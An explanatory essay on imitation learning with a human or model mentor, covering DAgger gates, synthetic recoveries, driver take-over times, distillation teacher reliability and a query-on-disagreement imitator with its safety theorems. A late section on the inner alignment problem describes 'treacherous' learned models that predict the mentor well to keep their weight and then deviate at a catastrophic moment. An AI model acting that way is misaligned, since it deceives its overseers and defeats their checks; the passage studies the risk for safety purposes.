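Labelling every state is exhausting for a person, though easy for a language model. Many variants of DAgger therefore use a *gate*, a rule for when the mentor steps in. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. SafeDAgger trains an extra model to predict whether the agent's action would be close to the mentor's, and withholds control from the agent when the prediction is that it would not. EnsembleDAgger trains several policies and also withholds control when they disagree too much. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it seems to be in trouble.

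A gate can prevent some accidents during training, which plain DAgger does not try to do. But a person running the gate has to watch all the time, and a gate run by the agent works only if the agent's uncertainty rises before it makes a mistake.

Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, developed an agent-run gate in which the robot also shows the mentor what it plans to do. One of their tests involved a robot arm that puts coloured bolts into an engine block on command. For each command the robot works out a plan, such as which bolt to pick up and where to put it, along with a measure of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the plan appears on a screen and the operator has three options:

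- **Approve it.** The robot carries out the plan and adds it to its training data.
- **Correct it.** The operator marks the right bolt and location, and the robot uses those.
- **Relabel it.** If the command was for a red bolt and the plan picks up a yellow one, the operator can save the plan as a correct response to a *different* command. The robot still needs a correction for the current one.

The threshold depends on how many mistakes the developer wants to catch. Suppose the target is 90% of the robot's wrong plans, and the robot also asks at random 20% of the time, whatever its uncertainty. If the threshold alone catches 87.5% of wrong plans, the random questions catch a fifth of the remaining 12.5%, which brings the total to 90%.

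That threshold is hard to find because the robot only learns whether a plan was right when it asks, and it mostly asks when it is uncertain. Its evidence therefore contains too few confident mistakes. Luijkx and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many of the unchecked plans were wrong. In a test on handwritten digits with a 90% target, the full method caught 89.9% of errors, compared with 62.8% without the estimates.

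In simulated tasks, the agents matched or beat those trained with earlier gates and needed fewer full corrections. They did better with objects that had never appeared in a command, because relabelled mistakes sometimes involved those objects. However, the objects had been on the table during training, so the agents had already seen them and only their use as targets was new. The savings in human time are less clear. In the bolt task, approving a plan took about 37 seconds in total and correcting one took about 40, because most of that time was spent moving the arm.

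Catching 90% of mistakes would help the canal robot, but not enough. Suppose again that every uncaught error is a fall, and that the operator always answers correctly and in time. The gate then cuts the error rate per step from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the chance of a fall on a 100-step trip from 9.5% to about 1%. Over 100 trips, the robot still has a 63% chance of falling in at least once. The 90% is also an average over recent mistakes, so the gate could miss a much larger share of mistakes in a new kind of state where the robot is confidently wrong.

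Gates also need a mentor who is available to answer. Lemmel and colleagues point out that a robot that has run unattended for a week has no mentor nearby when a sensor fails. They trained a group of policies that each receive a different random subset of the sensor readings. When one sensor goes wrong, the policies that do not rely on it keep working, and the others learn from the group's combined choice. In simulations, this restored performance to near its original level, while groups in which every policy received every reading did not recover. The method substitutes for a mentor only if enough of the policies still choose the right action. It would not help a robot whose sensors all correctly detect an edge that none of its policies has encountered before.

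### Adding recoveries to the recording in advance

Another approach is to record a wider range of situations before the robot makes any mistakes of its own. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) introduced an influential version, which adds small random disturbances to the mentor's actions during the demonstration. The robot drifts off course and the mentor brings it back, so the recording includes recoveries.

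For the canal robot, the system would nudge the steering at random while the operator drives. If the nudges push the robot up to 20 centimetres from the middle, the recording will show how to return from that distance, but not from the edge, a metre away. Larger nudges would push the robot to the edge and put it at risk, though the operator would be at the controls.

The size of the nudges should therefore match the size of the mistakes the trained robot will make. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) explains that DART estimates the pattern of these mistakes by comparing the agent's actions with the mentor's. Someone still has to guess how large the final mistakes will be, and if the guess is poor, the mentor has to repeat the demonstrations. The mentor also has to control the robot while the nudges make it twitch.

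Wang and Kantor add the disturbances by computer, after recording a mentor stepping in to help the robot. Their system estimates the size of the policy's errors, shifts the recorded positions by random amounts of about that size, and computes a smooth path, or synthetic recovery, from each shifted position back to the mentor's route. They tested it on simulated robot arms in cluttered spaces, with an automatic planner as the mentor. On a simple flat arm, behaviour cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time. Five rounds of mentor interventions raised this to 87.3%, and adding synthetic recoveries raised it to 89.3%. In a more realistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, one round of interventions alone did not help (57.4%, against 58.0% for behaviour cloning), but adding synthetic recoveries raised success to 68.8%. The standard errors in that simulation were around five points, so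 the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

The best disturbance size also changed as the policy improved. In the flat-arm task, large disturbances worked best in the first round and small ones by the fourth. This makes sense if useful practice comes from states the current policy is likely to reach.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, also did without interventions. Their policies plan 20 actions at a time. During training, the system slightly alters the robot's recorded joint positions, as if the arm had drifted, and requires only the last ten planned actions to match the demonstration, so the policy can use the first ten to find its own way back. Across 51 simulated tasks, this raised the average success rates of six types of policy by 6.7 to 11.8 percentage points. These figures use the best disturbance setting for each task, which probably overstates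 the benefit somewhat. When all 20 actions still had to match, altering the joint positions changed success rates by only −3.1 to +3.2 points.

Neither of the 2026 methods has a mentor check the synthetic recoveries. Both assume that the agent should return to the demonstrated route after a small deviation, which is sensible for an arm a few centimetres out of place. It could be wrong for a robot that has slid to the far side of a bollard, which blocks the direct way back. Park and Lee's method also changes only the robot's position, so it cannot create a state in which something else has changed, such as one with a branch lying across the path.

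## How good is the mentor's advice in states the mentor would never have entered?

DAgger's proof assumes that the mentor's labels are right, but many of those labels are for states the mentor has always avoided. The canal operator knows the middle of the path very well, but a robot that needs help is usually away from the middle.

### Four bad answers beside a canal

Suppose the robot always asks when it is in trouble and the operator always replies. The robot can still end up in the water.

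A deferring agent may ask for help too late. If three of a robot's wheels are already over the edge, it will fall whatever the operator says, because no safe action remains.

The operator may lack the skill to find a safe action even when one exists. Suppose the robot has two wheels on wet grass and could get out safely by reversing slowly in a straight line. An operator who has never driven on grass might instead turn the wheels hard towards the path, making the robot slide sideways into the canal.

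The operator may instead have the skill but lack the time or context to use it. For example, the request might arrive during a phone call, with the screen showing grass and a tilted horizon. The robot keeps sliding during the several seconds the operator needs to work out which side the water is on.

Finally, the operator and the robot may observe different things. Say the operator watches through a camera on a lamp post, sees water to the robot's right and correctly answers "left". The robot's own camera shows only grass, so it learns to turn left on grass. If it sees only grass again next week while driving home with the water on its left, it will turn left into the canal.

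Practice on grass would make the operator more skilled, but it would not help a robot that asks too late or learns from a different view.

### Drivers with a few seconds to take over

Some cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. This is a query under time pressure. SWOV's *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a summary by a Dutch road safety institute, describes a meta-analysis of 129 studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that the mean time before drivers deliberately steered or braked ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across those studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than the mean, so a system designed around the mean would give them too little time.

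The first movement is also only the start of a manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues looked at the time limits that earlier experimenters had recommended, which ran from 5 to 15 seconds. On average these allowed six seconds on top of a take-over time of 2.65 seconds. A robot at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second would cover about 12 metres in the combined time, so it has to ask well before it reaches the edge, or stop when it asks. But drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm.

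*Take-over performance in evasive manoeuvres* (Happee, Gold and colleagues, 2017) compares drivers taking over from automation with people who were already driving. It analyses 243 evasive manoeuvres in a simulator, where drivers at 120 km/h found their lane blocked five or seven seconds ahead. Drivers taking over from automation first braked or steered 0.64 seconds later, but then passed the obstacle with about the same clearance. Four collisions occurred after automated driving and none in manual driving, a difference that is not statistically significant. The analysis left out drivers who never tried to swerve, so it doesn't measure how often people failed to respond.

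Happee and colleagues also cite estimates that with less than about 0.6 seconds to impact, swerving cannot physically prevent a collision, and that with less than one second, drivers can't manage it in practice. Between those limits, a safe action exists, but no human mentor can provide it.

In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) gave drivers a situation that was harder to understand. Their 113 drivers read a scrolling text for about six minutes while a simulated car drove them at 110 km/h. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds away, with two faster cars approaching in the next lane. Drivers could merge between the fast cars, slow down and merge behind both, or stop. Despite these three safe options, 50 drivers collided, mostly with the first fast car, which had entered their blind spot three seconds after the request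 to take over.

Right after the drive, the researchers asked people to mark where the other vehicles had been and how fast they were going. Drivers who had avoided a collision scored higher, which suggests that missing context caused some of the crashes. They also did better on a test of spatial memory, but both differences are statistically weak. The researchers chose a scenario that roughly half of drivers were known to fail, so the 44% collision rate is not typical.

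Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, pooled 51 experiments and found that the forms of information support then in use did not affect how well drivers took over. Drivers took over less well when they had been doing something else during automated driving, especially if the activity competed with driving for the same mental resources. Better information alone may therefore not be enough for an operator who answers requests between other jobs.

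These drivers were at least dealing with a familiar kind of vehicle and road. An operator facing a tilted robot on a wet bank would probably do worse, unless the robot can safely wait.

### Labels after the event

Time is less of a problem with DAgger because the mentor can label a run after it ends, but an early test with people still went badly. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten students trained a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. Each then gave 40 more and, for a separate policy, labelled 40 of the robot's own runs by watching them at half speed and marking with a mouse what the robot should have done.

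The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, against about 40% for those trained partly on labelled runs. The robot's own runs included awkward positions that called for reversing or sudden changes of direction, which may be harder to learn. The labels were also poor. Laskey and colleagues had five of the students drive the robot and then use the mouse to reproduce the controls they had just used. The two sets of controls had a correlation of 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement.

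The students had just driven through those states, so unfamiliarity can't explain that mismatch. A person with a controller sees what each movement does and adjusts, while a person labelling a video has to imagine the result. In 100 simulated grid worlds with a mentor that always picked the best action, labels on the robot's own states beat demonstrations when the policy was simple and matched them when it was flexible.

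Even correct labels can mislead a robot whose policy is too simple. Laskey and colleagues prove this with a robot that makes three left-or-right choices per run but can only learn "always left" or "always right". In three of four demonstrations, the mentor goes left all three times. In the fourth, a disturbance pushes the robot onto the right-hand branch at the first step, and the mentor's choices are left, right, right. "Always left" is the better policy, averaging half an error per run compared with one for "always right".

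Suppose the robot starts from a single demonstration, and that demonstration was disturbed. The robot learns "always right", so every later run follows the right-hand branch, where the mentor correctly answers left, right, right. Because most of these labels are "right", collecting more of them only reinforces the mistake. This happens a quarter of the time with one starting demonstration and becomes rarer with more. A policy that could choose different actions at different points would avoid it.

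Later methods such as DART and HG-DAgger let people give corrections from the controls instead. Ten people on one task is a small sample, but the result is a good reason to check labels against what the same people do when driving.

### Language models that score a student's text

On-policy distillation applies a similar idea to language models. A small "student" model writes an answer, and a "teacher" model, usually a stronger one, then computes how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word). For each token, the training signal is

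log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

A positive signal makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one less likely. The teacher has all the time it needs, but it is scoring text it might never have produced.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, measured how often the signal points the wrong way. They took one correct and one incorrect response from a 1.7-billion-parameter student for each of 500 mathematics questions. They counted the signal on the final answer as wrong if it was negative for a correct answer or positive for an incorrect one. It was wrong 30.6% of the time with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 34.7% with a 30-billion one and 50.6% with a 235-billion one. The largest teacher's error rate was close to 50% because its signal was negative for nearly all answers, whether correct (97.8%) or incorrect (96.6%).

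This measure probably makes the teachers look worse than they are. If the student gives a correct answer a probability of 0.999 and the teacher gives it 0.98, the signal is negative even though both probabilities are high. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines a more direct test, based on how often each possible next token leads to a correct answer. Suppose one token leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and another 30%. A student that picks each half the time succeeds 55% of the time. Following a teacher that picks the better token 70% of the time would raise this to 65%. Following one that picks the worse token 80% of the time would lower it to 40%.

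A bigger teacher is not always better. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the benefit of training depended on whether the teacher's signal separated correct from incorrect student answers, rather than on the teacher's own ability.

Some teachers fail in the opposite direction. In *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026), the teacher gave the student's words increasingly high probabilities as it read further into a turn, and its scores gradually stopped separating good continuations from bad ones. This effect did not accumulate across turns, because the conversation format deleted the student's earlier reasoning. Across turns, the teacher's scores were reliable until the student took a wrong action, which is when a struggling agent starts to need advice.

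Distance from the teacher's usual behaviour is a plausible cause of these problems. In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher and a student to move towards different targets on a plane. The teacher's guidance was reliable near its own route and became noisier further away. Training methods that judge an early step by adding up all the later signals make this worse. If the noise is independent at each step and grows in proportion to the step number, the squared error for the first step of a *T*-step run is proportional to 1² + 2² + … + *T*². Going from 10 steps to 100 then multiplies the squared error by about 880.

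Researchers have tried several repairs:

- Zhang and colleagues trained on only the beginning of each answer. With the first quarter of the maximum length, average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 55.0%, against 54.8% with full answers, and training took 10.2 hours instead of 29.7. With the first tenth, accuracy fell to 53.3%, although a second pair of models did slightly better with the first tenth than with full answers. Late feedback may have been unreliable, or it may just have been redundant.
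- *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) lets the teacher continue the student's text for a while. The teacher becomes more certain as it writes, but each extra word also moves the text further from what the student would write next.
- *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) checks whether the teacher is reliable on each problem and withdraws its signal if it isn't. The student can then learn from an automatic check of its answers. The canal robot has no such check that it can run before it moves.

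Good results after training do not show that the advice was good. Ding and Zhang's student improved about as much when it trained only on responses with wrong signals as when it trained without them. A fixed penalty on the student's least likely tokens, with no teacher, also worked about as well. The same may not be true of DAgger-style training, where the agent copies actions that the mentor has written out.

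### When the mentor can see more

In a variant called self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but is given extra information, such as the reference answer. It may therefore favour one valid approach because of information the student lacks. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026) represents the teacher's advice as a mixture over several hidden routes to success.

The lamp-post camera gives a simple case of such a mixture. Suppose the water is on the robot's left half the time and on its right the other half, and the robot's images look the same in both cases. The operator's labels are all correct, but the robot can at best learn from them to turn left with probability 1/2, because its images lack the one bit of information each decision needs, which is the side the water is on.

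Restricting the operator to the robot's own camera would remove the contradiction, but it would also hide the water from the operator. Giving the robot the lamp-post view would be better. If that is impossible, the robot can still follow the operator's answer when it is given, as long as it doesn't treat that answer as a rule for every image that looks the same.

### Staying away can be a sign of knowledge

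A mentor who has never entered a state may still understand it well. The operator may have kept to the middle for weeks because they knew that wet grass is slippery and the bank is steep. People also transfer skills between situations, so someone who has driven a car on snow may know what to do with a sliding robot.

Machine mentors can also recover from other agents' mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired software after a weaker agent's 29 failed turns, although Lauffer and colleagues had not told it that a different model had taken those turns. One success does not show how often mentors can do this.

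An operator can know that a state is dangerous without knowing how to get the robot out of it. Recognizing the danger is enough to give advice such as "stop" or "don't go there", which may be all the robot needs if it asks early and can stop safely. Once the robot is sliding, it needs an operator who knows how to get it out. A recording of careful driving can't show whether the operator knows this, but the developer could find out by tilting a robot on a wet lawn, far from any water, and asking the operator to drive it off.

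### When the agent is right and the mentor is wrong

Agents can also be more capable than the people they ask. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in theoretical physics, each with a known answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right without human hints.

The model's score was lower at first because the researchers marked several of its answers wrong for not matching the experts' solutions. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and in each of these cases the model's answer matched the corrected solution. An agent that deferred to the experts would have replaced these correct answers with wrong ones and still had zero regret relative to the mentor.

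The experts had chosen these problems themselves, in their own fields, and were not limited to a few seconds, so their errors came from the difficulty of the work rather than from an unfamiliar state. They eventually accepted the right answer, so a mentor may be able to check a proposal that they could not have produced. But checking takes care. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent mistakes by AI models into real model errors, grader errors and defects in the benchmark, such as a wrong reference solution. A mentor can review a physics problem this way, but cannot do so when a robot is already sliding.

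When an agent is a better judge than its operator, a disagreement between them is weak evidence that the agent is wrong. Suppose a robot judges correctly whether an action is safe 98% of the time and its operator 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 6.8% of cases, and the robot is right in 72% of those. A rule that always sides with the operator would therefore be wrong in most disagreements.

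The operator can still make the robot safer. If the robot acts only when both of them judge an action safe, it takes an unsafe action only when both are wrong. That happens in 0.1% of cases, while the robot alone is wrong in 2%. But the rule also blocks about 7% of safe actions, which is acceptable only if the robot can stop without danger. The 0.1% figure holds only if their errors are independent, which is least likely in a state that is new to both of them.

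## What can an imitator promise if it asks whenever its models of the mentor disagree?

The gates described earlier can miss mistakes that the agent makes confidently, in which case it doesn't ask for advice. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues analyse an imitator that keeps many models of the mentor at once. It acts alone only as far as the plausible models agree, and otherwise lets the mentor act.

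This imitator learns continually over a single run, without practice or resets. It aims to choose actions with the same probabilities as the mentor, so the theorems guarantee only that its behavior will resemble the mentor's.

### One step by hand

A *mentor model* is a policy that might be the mentor's. Each model starts with a prior weight, which is the probability the imitator assigns to it before seeing any evidence, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the imitator goes through the same procedure:

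1. It ranks the models by weight. It retains a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The developer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any retained model gives. It takes the action on its own with that probability.
3. It queries the mentor with the probability left over, and the mentor then chooses the action.
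4. After a query, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the mentor's choice, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The imitator's own actions leave the weights unchanged, because they are no evidence about the mentor.

Suppose the robot reaches a fork where both branches are safe and the operator sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. The robot has three models of the operator, and α is 0.01.

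| Model | Weight | Probability of left | Probability of right | Weight after the operator goes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.754 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.240 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.006 |

The cut-off for C is 0.01 times the combined weight of all three models, which comes to 0.01, so the robot keeps C along with A and B. C gives the lowest probability for left and A gives the lowest for right, both 0.1. The robot therefore goes left with probability 0.1, goes right with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.8.

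Suppose the robot asks and the operator goes left. C's weight then falls to 0.006, below the cut-off. If the models give the same probabilities at the next fork as at the first, the robot uses only A and B, so it goes left with probability 0.8, right with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.1. C could return later if the operator went right often enough. With α = 0.1, the robot would have left C out from the start and asked with probability 0.1 at the first fork too. A smaller α makes the robot more cautious and takes up more of the operator's time.

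### What the theorems promise

All the theorems assume realizability, so the mentor's true policy has some prior weight *w* above zero. Given that, the probability that the imitator retains the true model at every step of its life is at least

1 − α/*w*.

The chance that the imitator ever drops the true model is limited because the mentor's answers cannot, on average, raise the inverse of that model's weight. A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a 1/*K* chance of ever reaching *K* times its starting value. The imitator can drop the true model only if the model's weight falls from its starting value *w* to below α, so the inverse must grow by a factor of more than *w*/α. The chance of that is at most α/*w*, which is 10% when *w* = 0.1 and α = 0.01.

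The next theorem limits querying. Write θ_t for the probability of a query at step *t*, and |A| for the number of actions. Then

expected value of (θ_0³ + θ_1³ + θ_2³ + …) ≤ *s*, where *s* = |A| × (24/*w* + 12) / α³.

The cube comes from how the imitator learns. An existing type of argument bounds the sum of squared disagreements between plausible models, but only at steps that provide evidence about the mentor. Here a step provides such evidence only with probability θ_t, which contributes the third factor of θ_t.

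A finite sum of cubes still allows infinitely many queries, as long as they become rare. If θ_t fell like 1/√*t*, for example, the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps. But with two actions, *w* = 0.1 and α = 0.01, *s* is 504 million, so a robot that makes one decision per second could ask at every step for 16 years without violating the bound. If α stays at a tenth of *w*, making *w* ten times smaller makes *s* about 10,000 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could reduce it.

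As queries become rare, the imitator's choices also approach the mentor's, provided that it retains the true model. The remaining theorem concerns bad events, such as the robot falling into the canal within the first *t* steps. Let *p* be the probability of the event if the mentor acts throughout. Let *q* be the probability that the event happens with the imitator in charge while it retains the true model at every step. The proof shows that

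*q* × exp(−(*t*²*s*/*q*)^(1/3)) ≤ *p*.

As *p* approaches zero, *q* must too. An event that would be unlikely enough under the mentor therefore stays unlikely under the imitator, however bad it is. Unlike earlier theorems about imitation, this one doesn't require an upper limit on how much harm one event could do.

### "Unlikely enough" is a very small number

Setting *q* to 1 shows that this inequality bounds *q* below 1, and so rules anything out, only if *p* is less than exp(−(*t*²*s*)^(1/3)). With *s* = 504 million and a one-step life, that threshold is exp(−796), or about 2 × 10^−346. The paper's final formula, which solves the inequality approximately for *q*, gives almost the same threshold. For the bound to keep the imitator's probability below 1%, the mentor's would have to be under about 10^−1606. Over 1,000 steps, even a bound just below 1 needs a mentor probability of about 10^−34,562.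 No estimate of how often a human operator crashes will be anywhere near this low.

The imitator is much safer than the formula suggests, at least over short periods. It gives each action the lowest probability that any retained model assigns, so while it retains the true model, it is never more likely than the mentor to take an action on its own. Queries add θ times the mentor's probability, so no action can be more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the mentor. If A is the true model, the robot at the second fork goes right with probability 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.11, compared with 0.1 for the operator.

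So one step can at most double the probability of a bad event. Ten steps can multiply it by at most 1,024, which would turn a one-in-a-billion event into roughly a one-in-a-million event. After 30 steps the factor exceeds a billion and the argument is useless, unless queries have already become rare. We can't assume that they have, because the proof's limit on querying is an average over all possible lives, and a rare disaster might happen in the lives where the imitator asks unusually often. The formula is so loose because it has to allow for that possibility.

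None of this matters for events that the mentor would never cause. Any multiple of zero is zero, so such an event has probability zero under the imitator as long as the imitator retains the true model, however long it runs. This is the theorem's most useful result for safety. But the event's probability under the mentor must be exactly zero, so the result does not cover a mistake that an operator makes by accident once in a million turns.

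The remaining risk is that the imitator drops the true model, which happens with probability at most α/*w*. In the running example that is 10%, far too high for a robot that nobody can replace. Reducing it to one in a million would require α = 10^−7, which raises *s* to about 5 × 10^23. The developer also has to choose α without knowing *w*, and Cohen and colleagues say they have no general guidance on estimating it.

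### A travel agency with half a million models

In the paper's toy experiment, the imitator needs far fewer queries than the theorem allows. The mentor works for a travel agency with three fussy clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the mentor sends four yes-or-no answers to a booking team, such as whether the place should have a Michelin star. For each client and each question, the mentor answers yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 3^12 = 531,441 possible mentors, and the imitator has a model of each.

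A client quits when the recommendations so far fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who always wants a starred restaurant quits as soon as one recommended restaurant has no star.

Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with α = 10^−14, using 20 random seeds. It queried the mentor about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit. Clients ask for a restaurant on three steps in eight, so the mentor handled about 4% of the requests. After 1,000 steps of one run, the imitator was still cautious. The retained models gave one possible recommendation to the second client probabilities between 11% and 44%, and the imitator used the lowest of these, 11%.

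If all the models start with equal weight, α/*w* is about five in a billion, so the imitator was almost certain to retain the true model. The theorem's limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities is then about 2 × 10^50, although the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. The experiment suggests that the algorithm can be practical even where the bound is useless. But it is weak evidence about novel states, because the list of models was built to include the true mentor and the imitator has usually encountered all three clients after the first few dozen steps.

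### Disagreement as a test for novelty

Suppose the robot has two equally weighted models that agree in the middle of the path but not on the edge, where one steers back and the other drives straight on. When the robot first reaches the edge, each action has probability zero under one of the models. The robot therefore asks with probability 1, and a single answer eliminates one of the models.

An ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages the models by weight, would drive straight on half the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general weakness. In a novel situation, a careful predictor has to give some probability to actions the mentor would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out. Taking the minimum across the retained models removes that probability, provided the true model is one of them.

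The robot asks when its retained models disagree about what to do, so it doesn't need a separate measure of how unusual a state is, such as its distance from earlier states. If someone paints the hedge blue and no retained model depends on the hedge's colour, the robot drives on without asking. But it asks in a state that looks almost the same as yesterday's if the models give different actions for it. This seems a better use of the operator's time than asking about everything unfamiliar.

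A long recording gives the true model more weight before the robot starts work. If each recorded action rules out half of the remaining weight, 17 actions raise the true model's weight from one in a million to more than one in ten. But recordings from the middle of the path leave the two models that differ on the edge with equal weight.

### When all the models agree and are wrong

Suppose instead that every model on the robot's list follows the hedge, while the real operator follows the painted line. The hedge and the line run side by side for most of the path, but then the hedge bends towards the water. All the models give the same action, so the probability of a query is zero and the robot drives into the canal. Even if it survived, it would do the same thing next time, because only the operator's choices can change the models' weights and the robot never asks for one.

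Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is often infeasible, since a computer model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. They think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid a bad event if the best model on its list gave that event a low probability, but they have not proved this.

The imitator also has to compare every model on the list, which is impossible for a realistic list. An obvious substitute is a group of neural networks, with the imitator asking for help when they disagree. The 2024 paper describes this as a possible step in the right direction, but expresses reluctance to endorse it where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same data in the same way may well make the same mistakes.

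*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models that answer medical questions. A model that has learned an error from its training data can give the same wrong answer eight times in a row, so agreement among its answers is poor evidence that they are right. When the study presented evidence against consensus answers, 14.0–26.5% of the wrong ones changed, compared with 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones. Challenging a consensus therefore helps identify errors, but about three quarters or more of the wrong answers did not change.

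The theorems also assume the mentor answers every query immediately, whatever the state. The theorem about bad events also requires what the paper calls *fairness*: neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to whether the imitator or the mentor chose an earlier action. A human operator could easily break this condition. As the robot learns, it leaves longer gaps between queries, and an operator who has had nothing to do for an hour may give worse answers than one who has been driving all morning.

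Another practical problem, raised in the online discussion of the paper, is that many agents might stop to ask at the same moment. One operator could look after 100 delivery robots in ordinary weather, but the first snowfall might make the models within each robot disagree, so that all 100 ask at once.

### How many wrong models have to be ruled out?

The discussion followed *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the forum post in which Cohen announced the paper. The inner alignment problem is the worry that training could select a model with goals of its own. Such a model, which commenters called treacherous, might predict the mentor accurately for years, because accurate predictions keep its weight high, and then make a false prediction when acting on it would be disastrous. The imitator's defence is that the true model would disagree at that moment and so trigger a query.

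A critic replied with an example in which this defence requires many queries. Imagine 1,000 equally weighted models, one of them true, and 1,000 decisions. At each decision, 999 models agree and one dissents. The dissenter is wrong every time but one, when it is the true model and the other 999 all recommend a catastrophe. The imitator can't identify that occasion in advance, so it has to ask every time until it arrives, and the number of queries can grow in proportion to 1/*w*. For a model of a human, the critic thought *w* was probably below 2^(−10^14), which would make such a guarantee worthless.

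Cohen considered the example unrealistic because most wrong models would fail early, many at a time. If each answer eliminates half of the wrong models, 20 answers reduce a million of them to about one. The main ones left would then be treacherous models that predict well and go wrong at different, carefully chosen times. The number of further queries would depend on how much weight those models have compared with the true one.

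Cohen and the critic disagreed about this ratio. A model's prior weight typically halves with every extra bit in its description. The critic argued that, for models a trillion bits long, the true one might easily need 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one, which would make the ratio about 10^30. Cohen guessed that the true model would be shorter, since a treacherous one has to compute both what the mentor would do and when to deviate. The critic answered that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Neither argument settles the question, and the theorem takes *w* as given.

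Another commenter sketched a rule that needs fewer queries, for deterministic mentors and two actions, assuming that treacherous models have a combined prior weight of at most ε and that the true model has at least δ. The agent adds up the prior weight behind each action, counting only models that have never been wrong. It acts without asking if one action leads by more than ε, because treacherous models could not have produced that lead by themselves, or if the other action has no support. Otherwise it asks. At first, each answer removes about half of the remaining weight. Once the total is close to ε, each answer removes at least one model with a weight of δ or more. The agent therefore makes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries. With ε = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, that is about 10,000, nearly all from the second term. The critic replied that ε/δ could well be 2^100 or more, which would make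 this rule unworkable too.

Participants also disagreed about whether the result applies to neural networks. One at first objected that the paper had assumed the problem away, but withdrew the objection after realising that the Bayesian calculation represents the training process, not the model that training produces. A narrower concern remained that ordinary training finds one network, whereas the imitator needs many plausible ones, and networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. Suggested remedies included starting from different random settings and evolving a varied population, but nobody could guarantee that the results would include a network resembling the mentor.

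In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that the danger is smaller than the critics feared. They examine six arguments that a very capable imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including the one about deceptive models, and conclude that all six are mistaken. Even if they are right, the robot by the canal could still be lost to an ordinary modelling error, such as following the hedge.

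### Replacing the true model with a safe one

Later work has relaxed realizability in different ways. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give a condition under which an agent avoids quadratically growing errors even if it can't represent the mentor's policy. When it can't, their algorithm aims for the best policy the agent can represent. But the algorithm repeatedly restarts the agent in states from the mentor's demonstrations, so an agent with only one life can't use it.

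*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes that at least *m* of *k* models are safe, without knowing which, instead of assuming that one is true. Its algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *m* lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all *k* probabilities. If it rejects the output, it tries again, and it abstains after *R* rejections. The probability of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average probability of one for the *m* safest models.

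With *m* = 1 and *R* = 1, this algorithm produces each output with the lowest probability that any model gives it. The imitator follows the same rule, except that it queries instead of abstaining. Suppose three models of the operator on wet grass give probabilities of 0, 0.3 and 0.5 to steering towards the water, and the remaining probability to steering towards the path. With *m* = 1, the robot never steers towards the water and abstains half the time. With *m* = 2, it abstains only a quarter of the time but steers towards the water 15% of the time. So for a single decision, the imitator's rule requires only that one retained model be safe, and that model doesn't have to be the true one.

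The guarantee gives no protection if all the models are unsafe, as they are at the bend in the hedge. It also requires the safe models to overlap, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the algorithm would often abstain. With *m* = 1, a single bad model can make the algorithm abstain every time.

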